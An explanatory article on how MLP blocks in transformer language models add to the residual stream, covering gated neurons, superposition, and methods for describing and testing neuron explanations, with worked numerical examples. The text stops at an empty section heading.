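# What MLP Blocks Do to the Residual Stream in Transformers

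## The MLP block, the residual stream and the terms used to describe them

An MLP block is one of the two kinds of processing step in a transformer, the neural-network design behind almost all current language models. MLP stands for multilayer perceptron, and many papers call it a feed-forward network, or FFN. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and produces a score (a logit) for every token that might come next. A few dozen layers sit between input and output, each with an attention block followed by an MLP block.

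Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a network computes its outputs, based on its weights and internal activity. MLP blocks have long been harder to interpret than attention layers. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) set out the description of the transformer that most of the field still uses, but they studied small models without MLP blocks, which they listed as a major weakness of the work.

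### One token through one layer

The model first turns each token into a vector, its embedding. In gpt-oss-120b, an open model that OpenAI released in August 2025, that vector has 2,880 entries and keeps this size through all 36 layers, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). Whatever happens to the token after that happens by addition. The attention block computes a vector and adds it to the one already there, and the MLP block then does the same:

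x_mid = x + Attn(x and the vectors at earlier positions)

x_next = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

The running total is called the residual stream. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) unrolls these two equations over many layers to show that the stream at any depth equals the embedding plus the outputs of all the attention and MLP blocks up to that point. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix turns this total into logits.

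Only attention moves information between positions. An MLP block applies the same function to the vector at each position, using only that vector as input. In "The capital of France is", the MLP blocks at the last word can use information about France only if an attention block has already moved it to that position.

Whatever a block adds stays in the sum unless a later block adds its negative. The stream also has far fewer dimensions than there are neurons adding to it. Elhage and colleagues point out that one MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. By layer 25 of a 50-layer model, about 100 times as many neurons have added to the stream as it has dimensions, and the later layers contain about as many again.

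The equations omit normalisation. Before a block takes its input from the stream, the model normalises a copy of it, now usually with RMSNorm, which divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries and then multiplies each entry by a learned constant. The stream itself stays unnormalised, so the sum remains exact. Because the block receives the normalised copy, its output depends on the direction of the stream and hardly at all on its length. If the whole stream were multiplied by ten, the MLP would add practically the same vector. Most formulas in the literature, and those below, leave normalisation out because the division is by one number for any single input, and researchers can fold the learned constants into the neighbouring weight matrices.

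Some recent models change this design. Google's Gemma 2 normalises a block's output as well as its input before adding the output to the stream, as *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) describes, and the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) also lists norms on both sides. In such a model each neuron still pushes the stream along a fixed direction, but how far it pushes depends on the activations of all the other neurons in the block. DeepSeek-V4 widens the stream to several parallel vectors per token, and a matrix mixes them at every layer before the block's output is added (DeepSeek, 2026). The stream is therefore no longer a simple sum of what each layer added. The MLP still takes one vector and returns one, so the description of its interior below also applies to DeepSeek-V4.

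### The block as a sum over neurons

The plain MLP block, the kind in the original transformer of 2017, consists of two matrix multiplications with a simple nonlinear function f between them:

MLP(x) = W_out f(W_in x + b)

W_in has one row per neuron. The dot product of that row with x, plus the neuron's entry in b, gives a single number. The function f acts on this number alone, and the result is the neuron's activation, h_i. In the original transformer f was ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. W_out has one column per neuron, and multiplying by W_out means scaling each column by its neuron's activation and adding up the results:

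MLP(x) = h_1 w_1 + h_2 w_2 + … + h_n w_n

Here w_i is column i of W_out, the neuron's output vector. Once training ends, the output vectors are the same for every token of every text. Only the n activations vary. (Some models also add a constant bias vector at the end.)

Most open models now use a gated version. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, replaced the first matrix and its nonlinearity with a product of two terms. The variant that caught on is SwiGLU:

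MLP(x) = W_down ( SiLU(W_gate x) ⊙ W_up x )

SiLU(z) is z times the sigmoid of z, a smooth function similar to ReLU, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Each neuron now has two reading weight vectors, a row of W_gate and a row of W_up, and its activation is the gate term times the up term. W_down has the same role as W_out, so the block's output is still a sum of activations times fixed output vectors, and only the formula for h_i has changed.

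Shazeer kept the number of parameters and the amount of computation equal across the versions by cutting the number of neurons from 3,072 to 2,048 in those with a third matrix. Log-perplexity on held-out text, where lower is better, was 1.677 with ReLU and 1.636 with SwiGLU. The paper offers no explanation and credits "divine benevolence". *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) lists Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 among the models that use SwiGLU, and still describes the theoretical reasons for its success as poorly understood. Plain blocks are also still in use. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes a 31.75-billion-parameter model whose MLPs have two matrices and a squared ReLU.

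### One gated neuron by hand

This example uses a two-dimensional stream and omits normalisation. A neuron has gate weights (1, 0), up weights (0, 1) and output vector (−0.5, 1). The stream enters the MLP block as x = (2, 1).

The gate weights select the first coordinate, 2, and SiLU(2) = 2 × 0.881 ≈ 1.76. The up weights select the second coordinate, 1. The activation is 1.76 × 1 = 1.76, so the neuron adds 1.76 × (−0.5, 1) ≈ (−0.88, 1.76), changing the stream from (2, 1) to (1.12, 2.76). The table shows the same calculation for two other inputs.

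| Stream before | Gate term | Up term | Activation | Vector added | Stream after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 1.76 | 1 | 1.76 | (−0.88, 1.76) | (1.12, 2.76) |
| (2, −1) | 1.76 | −1 | −1.76 | (0.88, −1.76) | (2.88, −2.76) |
| (−1, 1) | −0.27 | 1 | −0.27 | (0.13, −0.27) | (−0.87, 0.73) |

With x = (2, −1) the gate is just as open as before, but the up term is negative, so the neuron subtracts its output vector. A plain ReLU neuron can never do this. The last row shows a smaller effect. SiLU dips slightly below zero for negative inputs, never lower than about −0.28, so a weakly negative gate flips the sign of the contribution. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) reports neurons in real models for which this dip matters, although people often treat SiLU as if it were ReLU.

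They also note that reversing the signs of both the up weights and the output vector doesn't change what the neuron does. At x = (2, 1), its activation would then be −1.76 and its output vector (0.5, −1), so their product would still be (−0.88, 1.76). A report that a gated neuron has a "negative activation" therefore means little without its output vector.

Normalisation would change the numbers but not the pattern. RMSNorm without learned constants turns (2, 1) into about (1.26, 0.63), and the activation drops to 0.62. Using a different gate also changes the numbers. *GC-MoE K3* (2026) describes the bounded product used in Kimi K3, 4 tanh(g/4) σ(g) × 25 tanh(u/25), where g and u are the gate and up values and σ is the sigmoid. It gives 1.63 for the first row, compared with 1.76 for SwiGLU, and keeps the absolute value of every activation below 100, however large the inputs.

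### Why the hidden layer has a privileged basis

We start with neurons because the nonlinearity acts on each one separately, which distinguishes their axes from the many others that could describe the same hidden vector. The arithmetic above doesn't by itself show that a single neuron is a sensible thing to study.

By contrast, the individual coordinates of the residual stream have no special standing in the architecture. If we rotate every vector in the stream and compensate by rotating every matrix that takes input from it or adds to it, the model's behaviour does not change. The coordinates of an MLP block's output also have no special standing, because that output is a vector in the stream.

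Rotating the axes of the hidden layer generally changes what the block computes, because the nonlinearity acts on each coordinate separately. Suppose two ReLU neurons have inputs (1, −1) before the nonlinearity. ReLU gives (1, 0). On axes turned by 45 degrees, the same input vector is (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, so turning back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). In a gated block, the entry-by-entry product also makes the result depend on the choice of axes. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) calls a set of axes that the architecture singles out in this way a privileged basis, and mostly keeps the word "neuron" for the axes of such a basis. The paper adds that a privileged basis makes meaningful properties more likely to line up with neurons, but does not guarantee it.

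In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest sets of units in Llama 3.1 8B that account for its choice between verb forms such as "is" and "are". The sets of neuron activations were about 100 times smaller than the sets of coordinates of the block's output. They hypothesize that the privileged basis explains this difference.

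The rotation argument does not hold exactly in trained models, where some individual coordinates of the residual stream behave differently from random directions. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) tentatively attribute this to the training algorithm Adam, which rescales its updates separately for each dimension.

### Features, polysemantic neurons and superposition

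A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, such as the text being in French or a verb probably coming next. Researchers usually model a feature as a direction, and the activation vector extends further in that direction when the property is more strongly present. Some methods, such as the sparse autoencoders and transcoders in "Replacing an MLP block with a sparse learned approximation", instead learn features as separate sparse units.

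The word "feature" has been hard to define more precisely. Elhage and colleagues (2022) tried "any function of the input", which allows arbitrary mixtures such as cat-plus-car, and "a property that humans understand", which excludes anything a protein-folding model may have discovered that biologists have not. They settled tentatively on a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, and admitted that this is slightly circular. Barez and colleagues require a feature both to predict the presence of a concept and to causally affect what the model does with it. The causal requirement is the useful part, since an experimenter can check it by changing the activation and watching the output. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) still lists the nature of features among the field's most significant open questions.

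A polysemantic neuron responds to several seemingly unrelated things. The standard explanation is superposition, which means that the model represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are almost, but not quite, perpendicular. Elhage and colleagues showed this in a tiny network with five features and two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 90 per cent of the time, the network stored all five, spread around the plane like the points of a pentagon:

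| Feature | Direction | Coordinates | Reading when only A is active | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0° | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| B | 72° | (0.31, 0.95) | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| C | 144° | (−0.81, 0.59) | −0.81 | 0 |
| D | 216° | (−0.81, −0.59) | −0.81 | 0 |
| E | 288° | (0.31, −0.95) | 0.31 | 0.31 |

The false readings on B to E are interference. ReLU removes the negative ones, and a bias of −0.31 before the ReLU would remove the other two but also lower A's reading to 0.69. The scheme works only when few features are active at once. For example, if B and E are present and A is absent, A's reading is 0.62.

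Five directions in a plane cannot all be close to perpendicular to one another, but the number of almost-perpendicular directions that fit in a space grows exponentially with its dimension. In the 2,880 dimensions of gpt-oss-120b, two directions picked at random typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so one active feature changes the reading of another by about 2 per cent of the first feature's strength.

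Superposition among neurons necessarily makes some of them polysemantic, because the layer represents more features than it has neurons. But polysemantic neurons don't imply superposition. In the simplest counterexample, from *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), a layer has exactly as many features as neurons, but the features lie along rotated axes, so every neuron responds to several of them. Superposition also doesn't require a feature to be spread across many neurons. The same paper gives a hypothetical example of 100 neurons that each represent one feature of Python code and one of romance novels. Barez and colleagues treat superposition in large language models as a hypothesis, not an established fact. They note that the methods used to separate superposed features can return interpretable features even where there is no superposition. The section "How far neurons correspond to single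 concepts" covers how polysemantic the neurons of current models are.

### How much of a model is MLP

In older transformers, the MLP blocks held about two thirds of each layer's weights. In the model from Shazeer's experiments, for example, the stream has 768 dimensions, so the four attention matrices in an encoder layer hold 4 × 768², or 2.4 million, weights. A plain MLP holds 2 × 768 × 3,072, or 4.7 million, and the gated version holds 3 × 768 × 2,048, which is the same number.

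The MLP share of parameters is now much higher in many open models. In gpt-oss-120b, MLP weights make up 114.71 billion of 116.83 billion parameters, about 98 per cent, and attention has less than 1 billion. The share is higher because a mixture-of-experts layer replaces one MLP block with many, called experts, and a small router that picks a few of them for each token. In gpt-oss-120b, the router is a linear map that scores all 128 experts from the token's vector. The four highest-scoring experts run, and the layer adds up their outputs, weighted by a softmax over those four scores. Only 5.13 billion parameters take part in processing a given token. About 3.6 billion of these, or 70 per cent, are MLP weights (4/128 of the MLP total), which is close to the earlier share of two thirds.

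Other recent models also use a mixture of experts. DeepSeek-V4-Pro activates 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters, and A.X K2, a South Korean model, activates 33 billion of its 688 billion, according to the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026). Kimi K3 routes each token to 16 of 896 experts, plus two shared experts that run on every token. Dense models, which have one MLP per layer, are also still in use. The 12- and 31-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 4 are dense, while the 26-billion version is a mixture of experts.

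The sum above still holds, with two changes. The router's weight for an expert multiplies the activations of all its neurons, and neurons in experts that did not run contribute exactly zero. A neuron can therefore contribute nothing for a reason unrelated to its own reading weights. In the first few layers of DeepSeek-V4, a fixed function of the token's identity determines the experts, so the choice does not depend on context. The number of neurons also grows. In the model in *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model*, a single layer has 128 routed experts of 1,856 neurons each and a shared expert of 3,712, for a total of 241,280 neurons on a stream of 2,688 dimensions. Of these, 14,848 run for any one token.

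### What there is to explain about a unit

Sharkey and colleagues divide the description of any component into what activates it and what happens once it is active, and they prefer descriptions that cover both. Every method in the following sections helps describe at least one of the two for some unit, which may be a neuron, a learned feature or a whole block.

A neuron's reading weights help determine what activates it, and its output vector helps determine what effect it has. In the two-dimensional example, they explain both completely. In a real model, the reading weights act on a stream that hundreds of earlier components have written to, so we cannot tell from the weights alone which texts will activate the neuron. Its output vector may shift the logits directly, or it may matter only because a later block responds to it. Knowing what activates a neuron does not tell us its effect, or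 vice versa. For example, two neurons with identical reading weights and opposite output vectors would be active on exactly the same texts, but together they would add nothing to the stream.

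## What makes an MLP neuron fire

A neuron's reading weights alone don't show which texts activate it, so researchers usually run a large corpus through the model, record where the neuron is most active, and look for what those places have in common.

### Reading weights as keys

*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020) did this for a small language model and proposed a view of MLP blocks that is still common. A key-value memory, an older kind of network component, compares its input with a list of stored vectors, the keys. It returns a mixture of other stored vectors, the values, weighted by how well each key matched. In a plain MLP block, the rows of W_in are the keys and the output vectors are the values. The only difference between the formulas is that a key-value memory passes the matches through a softmax, which fixes the total weight,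 so a higher weight on one key means less for the others. An MLP block has no fixed total, so any number of keys can match at once.

Geva and colleagues tested whether keys match patterns a person would recognise, which the algebra does not show. Their model had 16 layers of 4,096 neurons and was trained on Wikipedia text. They sampled ten neurons per layer and computed each one's activation on every prefix of every training sentence. "I love dogs", for example, has three prefixes: "I", "I love" and "I love dogs". For each neuron, a graduate student in language processing read the 25 prefixes with the highest activations, looked for patterns that recurred in at least three of them, and marked each pattern as shallow (such as a repeated word) or semantic (such as a shared topic).

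The students found at least one pattern for all 160 neurons, and 3.6 on average. Between 65 and 80 per cent of the prefixes fitted at least one pattern. Some examples:

| Layer | Pattern | Kind | One of the top prefixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ends with "substitutes" | Shallow | "In German service, they were used as substitutes" |
| 6 | Military, ends with "base" or "bases" | Both | "Aircraft from all four carriers attacked the Australian base" |
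| 10 | Being part of something | Semantic | "He was also a part of the Indian delegation" |
| 13 | Ends with a time range | Semantic | "Weekend tolls are in effect from 7:00 pm Friday until" |
| 16 | TV shows | Semantic | "From the original NBC daytime version, archived" |

Shallow patterns dominated layers 1 to 9, and semantic ones became more common in layers 10 to 16. Geva and colleagues also ran a test that did not rely on human judgement. For 1,600 neurons, they deleted the first, the last or a random token from each top prefix and measured how much the activation changed. Deleting the last token had the largest effect, but the effect was smaller in the upper layers. One would expect this from the architecture, because the stream read by a key in layer 1 contains little more than the current token's embedding and the output of one attention block, and 15 layers have added to it by layer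 16.

The average neuron had several patterns, and the students saw only its strongest activations, so the results don't establish that each key stands for a single pattern. In this model, 10 to 50 per cent of a layer's neurons are active on a typical input, so an average neuron is active on at least a tenth of the corpus, or about ten million positions, of which the students read 25.

### The two input directions of a gated neuron

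A gated neuron has two vectors of reading weights, so it is less obvious what its key would be. Write g for the dot product of the gate weights with the stream and u for the dot product of the up weights. The activation is SiLU(g) × u. The sigmoid factor in SiLU is 0.88 at g = 2 and 0.98 at g = 4, so once the gate is well open the activation is close to the plain product g × u. That product can be rewritten:

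g × u = ((g + u)² − (g − u)²) / 4

Both brackets are again dot products with the stream:

g + u = (w_gate + w_up) · x

g − u = (w_gate − w_up) · x

The activation therefore rises with the square of the stream's component along the sum of the two weight vectors, and falls with the square of its component along their difference. RMSNorm fixes the length of the block's input, so we compare streams of equal length. Among these, the one along w_gate + w_up gives the largest positive product and the one along w_gate − w_up gives the most negative. This is exact if the two weight vectors are equally long. If they are not, they need to be rescaled to equal length before adding or subtracting.

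Squaring discards the sign, so the formula gives the same product for a stream that points in exactly the opposite direction. The gate breaks this tie. The neuron from the previous section had gate weights (1, 0) and up weights (0, 1), so its sum is (1, 1) and its difference is (1, −1):

| Stream | g + u | g − u | Product g × u | Actual activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1.76 |
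| (2, −1) | 1 | 3 | −2 | −1.76 |
| (−2, −1) | −3 | −1 | 2 | 0.24 |
| (−2, 1) | −1 | −3 | −2 | −0.24 |

In the last two rows, the gate is closed and the activation is nearly zero, so only one input direction produces strong positive activations and one produces strong negative ones.

Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, call these directions the neuron's effective encoders. They derive them from the gradient of the activation, which is roughly u × w_gate + g × w_up when the gate is open. This gradient points along the sum when g and u are similar in size. They also found that most neuron activations in Gemma 3 4B are close to zero, with long tails on both sides. Strong activations fall into two groups of about equal size, both with a positive gate. In a sample of 300 neurons from three layers, the average direction at strong activations roughly agreed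 with the prediction.

For the negative case, Shabalin and Piotrowski give the direction as w_up − w_gate, which is the gradient when u = −g. The gradient points towards increasing signed activation, which for a negative activation means towards zero. The stream that drives the neuron strongly negative points the opposite way, along w_gate − w_up. In the example, the stream (1, −1) gives −0.73, while (−1, 1) closes the gate and gives only −0.27. The sign does not affect a comparison that uses absolute cosines, but it matters to anyone searching for the inputs that trigger the neuron. Shabalin and Piotrowski also say the two effective directions are nearly perpendicular because the gate and up weights are. But the dot product of the sum and the difference is |w_gate|² − |w_up|², so the two directions are perpendicular when the weight vectors are equally long, whatever the angle between them.

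The gate and up weights are close to perpendicular in most neurons of the 12 models that Gerstner and Schütze examined. Both can still partly match the same concept, because two perpendicular vectors of equal length each have a cosine of 0.71 with their sum. Gerstner and Schütze call this double checking. In one neuron of OLMo-7B, both weight vectors line up with "well" as the next word, and the highest activation in their sample was on "Oh" in a text that continued with "well". Double checking makes a neuron more selective, because only a quarter of all possible directions produce a positive activation through an open gate when the weights are perpendicular, compared with half if they were identical.

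The product formula fails for weakly negative gates, where SiLU is small but not zero. Gerstner and Schütze describe an example in OLMo, a neuron associated with the word "again". On the token "once", where "again" is a plausible continuation, the neuron's gate term is slightly below zero and its up term is positive, which produces a modest negative activation that promotes "again". A description based only on the two effective directions would leave out such cases.

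### Why the two signs need separate descriptions

The two effective directions are roughly perpendicular, so the inputs that make a neuron strongly positive may have nothing in common with those that make it strongly negative. Positive and negative activations also have opposite effects on the residual stream. A list of top examples ranked by absolute activation would mix the two kinds of input.

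Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, collected separate lists of the texts that produce the strongest positive and negative activations for every neuron in the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B. Sometimes the two lists are related. For example, one neuron is most negative on texts about the Pacific Northwest, such as Portland and Puget Sound, and most positive on texts that mention the east coast or the eastern Sierra. In other neurons, one sign hardly matters. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, show a neuron in the same model whose gate is open only for its negative activations, so its positive activations are all weak. Someone who looked only at its most positive activations would describe the wrong side of the neuron.

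### From top examples to a description

Llama 3.1 8B has 458,752 MLP neurons, so Choi and colleagues automated the work that Geva's students did by hand. They ran a million chat conversations and ten billion tokens of web text through the model and kept the excerpts with each neuron's most strongly positive and most strongly negative activations. They gave a language model, the explainer, 10 to 20 of these excerpts with the most active tokens highlighted, and it wrote a short description of what the excerpts had in common. The explainer did this 25 times per neuron with different selections of excerpts, and the researchers kept the description with the best automatic score.

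The repetition helps because single attempts vary widely. For one neuron in the last layer, the top excerpts included English capitals, Russian and Italian. One description of this neuron, about technical information and official documentation, scored 0.01, while another, about the word fragments "ab", "stab" and "LAB", scored 0.86. Over a sample of neurons that people had also described, the automatic descriptions averaged 0.61 and the human ones 0.55, at a cost of about five cents per neuron.

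An agent can test and revise its description of a neuron instead of relying on a single pass over fixed excerpts. It writes sentences that should and shouldn't activate the neuron, runs them through the model and revises the description. This should help most where the top excerpts share several properties but only one affects the neuron. For the learned features of sparse autoencoders, however, *automating interpretability with agents 2* reports no gain. An agent scored 82 per cent, a standard one-pass method 84 per cent and human experts with access to prompt testing 58 per cent. The post suggests that this may reflect a limit in the features rather than the method.

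For neurons with several kinds of trigger, *NeuronScope* (2026) groups the activating texts into clusters and describes each cluster separately. One neuron's texts formed two clusters, one for causation and one for the use of prepositions. A single description of both would have been either vague or wrong about half of the neuron's activity.

### How researchers test descriptions

In detection, the easiest test, a judge model reads the description and a passage and decides whether the neuron is active anywhere in the passage. Simulation is harder because the model has to predict an activation for every token. The researcher then compares the predictions with the real values, usually by correlation. In a third test, a model writes new text from the description alone, and the researcher checks whether the neuron fires on it.

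A description of a unit can be too broad or too narrow. If a unit responds to "stop" in some contexts, including after "don't", then "the word stop" would be too broad, and "stop after don't" might be too narrow. The research group EleutherAI points out that simulation favours the broad description, because a simulator that marks every "stop" can still achieve a high correlation.

OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata et al., 2023) was the first attempt to describe every neuron of a language model, covering all 307,200 MLP neurons of GPT-2 XL. GPT-4 wrote an explanation of each neuron, then simulated the neuron by predicting its activations from that explanation. For over 1,000 neurons, the predicted and actual activations had a correlation of at least 0.8, but the vast majority of explanations scored poorly. Human explanations were better than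 GPT-4's, and scores were lower for larger models. Bills and colleagues warned that even a high-scoring explanation only describes a correlation and might not hold on unfamiliar text.

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, then counted about 1,700 explanations that had scored at least 0.8 and audited 300 of them. They took an explanation to mean that the neuron has a positive activation on everything that fits it and on nothing else. To test whether the neuron was active on everything that fits, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit, put each into a sentence and ran the sentences through GPT-2 XL. To test whether it was active on nothing else, they searched a large corpus for strings on which the neuron was active and checked whether those strings fitted the explanation.

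Only 64 per cent of the strings that fitted the explanation activated the neuron (the precision), and only 50 per cent of the strings that activated the neuron fitted the explanation (the recall). The neuron for "days of the week", for example, was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and also in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. Within this group of 300, higher simulation scores did not go with better precision and recall (the correlation was −0.1).

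The cause is how OpenAI computed the score, using five top excerpts and five random ones. Huang and colleagues give the example of a neuron that responds only to "2000" but is explained as responding to "2000 and 2001". The mistake shows up only if one of the random excerpts contains "2001". If one excerpt in a thousand contains "2001", the chance of catching the mistake is about 0.5 per cent.

They also tested whether the neurons played the causal role their explanations implied. GPT-2 XL completes "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. If a neuron carries the year, giving it the activation it has for the year 2000 should change the answer to 2001. No single neuron had such an effect in any of their tasks. This is weak evidence against the explanations, since one neuron among thousands may contribute to an answer without deciding it. Comparing groups of neurons gave stronger evidence. On most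 tasks, swapping the activations of the neurons that GPT-4's explanations linked most confidently to a concept had no more effect than swapping those of randomly chosen neurons. Neurons selected because their activations tracked the concept in the test inputs had a much larger effect, which shows that the explanations had failed to identify the relevant neurons.

Part of the problem is vague wording. More than 30 per cent of the explanations contain "related to", and an explanation such as "mentions of pizza and related food items" leaves it unclear whether mozzarella counts. Huang and colleagues suggest using a formal language, such as a programming language, for explanations that have to support decisions.

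### The 2026 results and what they measure

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, reports much better results on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model with gated neurons. Agents ran experiments on the neurons and wrote the descriptions, which then went through all three kinds of test.

In the detection test, a judge model given a neuron's description predicted with 95 per cent accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a passage, with random text as the comparison. This shows that the descriptions are about the right subject, but not that they are precise. For a neuron that responds to Colorado, "places in the American West" would score almost as well, because random text seldom mentions Utah. OpenAI's five random excerpts have the same weakness, and finding such errors would require a precision test like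 that of Huang and colleagues. The judge's picks would also be less reliable in ordinary text if the neuron's triggers are rare. Suppose a judge is right 95 per cent of the time both on passages that activate the neuron and on passages that don't, and that the neuron fires in one passage in a hundred. Then only about 16 per cent of the passages that the judge picks out of ordinary text would activate the neuron.

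In the simulation, predicted activations recovered 73 per cent of the restorable damage from ablating the neuron. Ablation makes the model's predictions worse, and using simulated activations in place of the real ones partly reverses this. Unlike a correlation, this test gives most weight to the activations that the model's output depends on. The 73 per cent applies only to the high-activation regime, which Tigges and colleagues define as activations above a neuron's 97th percentile or below its 3rd. It does not measure how well the description predicts the other 94 per cent of activations.

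In the writing test, models used the descriptions to write text that made the neurons fire more strongly than any text in a corpus of ten billion tokens. This would be unlikely if the descriptions had only captured accidental similarities between the top excerpts. The result shows that text matching a description is enough to make the neuron fire, though other kinds of text may do so as well.

It is hard to tell how much of the improvement since 2023 comes from the neurons. The 2026 explainers are far more capable than GPT-4 was and could run experiments, the models studied have different architectures, and the two projects measured different things. In a mixture-of-experts model, a description may also partly capture the router's choice of experts.

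### Descriptions that change with the dataset

A neuron's top examples depend on which texts are searched. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi and colleagues reported that a unit in BERT, an earlier language model, could appear to encode one simple concept when it encoded something far more complex, and that its activation patterns could differ between datasets. They attribute this partly to the geometry of BERT's embeddings and partly to common corpora covering only a narrow slice of possible sentences.

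This frequently cited result applies less directly to MLP neurons, because the "neurons" in that study were coordinates of BERT's final embedding rather than hidden units of an MLP block. The privileged-basis argument doesn't apply to those coordinates. But random directions in the same space produced the same illusion. This matters for every method based on top examples, because a plausible pattern among 25 excerpts is not by itself evidence that the unit is special. Geva and colleagues did not include random directions in their annotation experiment.

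Researchers usually respond by searching more varied text. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) used the Pile, a collection of many smaller datasets, and found that the top examples for its neurons came from at least two of them. It acknowledges that a neuron whose highest activations all occur in one kind of text could still mislead. Choi and colleagues' mix of chat and web text serves the same purpose. Tigges and colleagues found a Colorado neuron with a rare second use for tornadoes, which a small corpus would miss.

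However, no corpus contains situations that nobody has thought of, as *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out about the Goodfire results. One reason to study a model's internals is to anticipate harmful behaviour in circumstances outside its training data, and accuracy on ordinary web text is weak evidence of accuracy there. The writing test partly answers this objection because it uses text from outside the corpus, but it tries only the kinds of text that the description suggests.

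### Weak activations

Top examples also don't show what a neuron does at ordinary activation levels. In image models, *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) found that the highest range of activations accounts for only a very small percentage of a neuron's causal effect. Weaker activations often came from very different inputs, which the top examples did not predict. The paper proposes describing a neuron as a weighted sum of several concepts. Choi and colleagues found a similar problem in Llama 3.1 8B, where neurons that mattered for a behaviour were sometimes active at levels their descriptions did not cover.

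Shabalin and Piotrowski measured the decline in Gemma 3 4B. They gave a judge model ten excerpts for each of two neurons and had it classify another excerpt as belonging to one or the other. With top excerpts, the judge was about as accurate for neurons as for transcoder features. With excerpts from the full range of activations, its accuracy fell for both, but more for neurons. The weaker activations still formed several coherent clusters, which suggests that a longer description could cover more of them.

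Tigges and colleagues reply that weak activations matter little to the model. In one model, removing the weakest 92.2 per cent of activations at each token raised the loss by only 2.9 per cent. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) applied the same limit on the increase in loss to 23 models. In the Gemma 3 family, the smallest model had to keep 37.9 per cent of its neurons at each token and the largest 21.5 per cent. Descriptions that cover only the top and bottom 3 per cent of activations would leave out most of the activations those models need.

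## What an MLP neuron writes to the residual stream

A neuron adds the same output vector on every text that activates it, so in principle one description could cover all texts. But the vector is a list of several thousand unlabeled numbers. Researchers usually try to interpret it by finding which tokens it makes more or less likely.

### Reading an output vector with the logit lens

The unembedding matrix, W_U, has one row per token in the vocabulary. At the end of the model, the dot product of a token's row with the normalised stream gives that token's logit. Multiplying W_U by a neuron's output vector w gives the change in each token's logit per unit of activation. This assumes that the vector reaches the end of the model without further processing, and it ignores the final normalisation. The technique is called the logit lens, a name from a 2020 post by the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist,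 who applied it to the whole residual stream.

Take the two-dimensional neuron from the first section, with output vector (−0.5, 1), and suppose that the vocabulary has three tokens:

| Token | Row of W_U | Dot product with output vector | Logit change at activation 1.76 | Logit change at activation −1.76 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland | (1, 0) | −0.5 | −0.88 | 0.88 |
| Dublin | (0, 1) | 1 | 1.76 | −1.76 |
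| Cork | (0.2, 0.9) | 0.8 | 1.41 | −1.41 |

When its activation is positive, the neuron promotes the two cities over the country, and when it is negative, the neuron does the reverse. For a gated neuron, we therefore need both ends of the ranked list and the sign the activation usually has. Only differences between the numbers matter, because raising every logit by the same amount leaves the probabilities unchanged.

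Following up on the key-value study, Geva, Caciularu and colleagues applied this reading to MLP output vectors in 2022. They argued that MLP blocks build predictions by promoting concepts, because many output vectors raise the scores of a group of related tokens. Later work uses the method routinely. For example, Gerstner and Schütze found a neuron near the end of OLMo-7B whose output vector scores highest on forms of "review". One of its strongest activations is on the line break after an e-book's description, where the reviews often begin.

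A neuron's output can also show what seemingly unrelated inputs have in common. Shone and Dunlap's first example is the neuron in Llama 3.1 8B whose gate opens only for negative activations. It adds "John" both in a prompt about the password cracker John the Ripper and in one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The automatic description of when it activates doesn't mention John. Other output vectors may mix several groups of tokens, which the method ROTATE tries to separate (see "Decomposing the weights of an MLP block").

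### Why the logit lens fails in early layers

The output vector of a neuron in the last layer passes only through normalisation before the unembedding. In OLMo-7B, whose layers run from 0 to 31, a neuron in layer 4 is followed by 27 more layers that take input from the stream, and whatever they add in response to the neuron's output vector is also part of its effect. The logit lens leaves out these later additions and assumes that the stream uses the same coordinates in layer 4 as at the end.

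Gerstner and Schütze looked briefly at a layer-4 neuron that is active on "Ireland". The logit lens puts "UK" and "London" at the negative end of its output vector, which suggests that the neuron makes British place names less likely. When they replaced the unembedding matrix with the embedding matrix, which turns tokens into vectors at the start of the model, "Ireland" was among the top tokens for the output vector and for both vectors of reading weights. In early layers, then, the choice of matrix can change what a neuron appears to be about, and neither matrix accounts for the layers between it and the neuron.

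### The Jacobian lens

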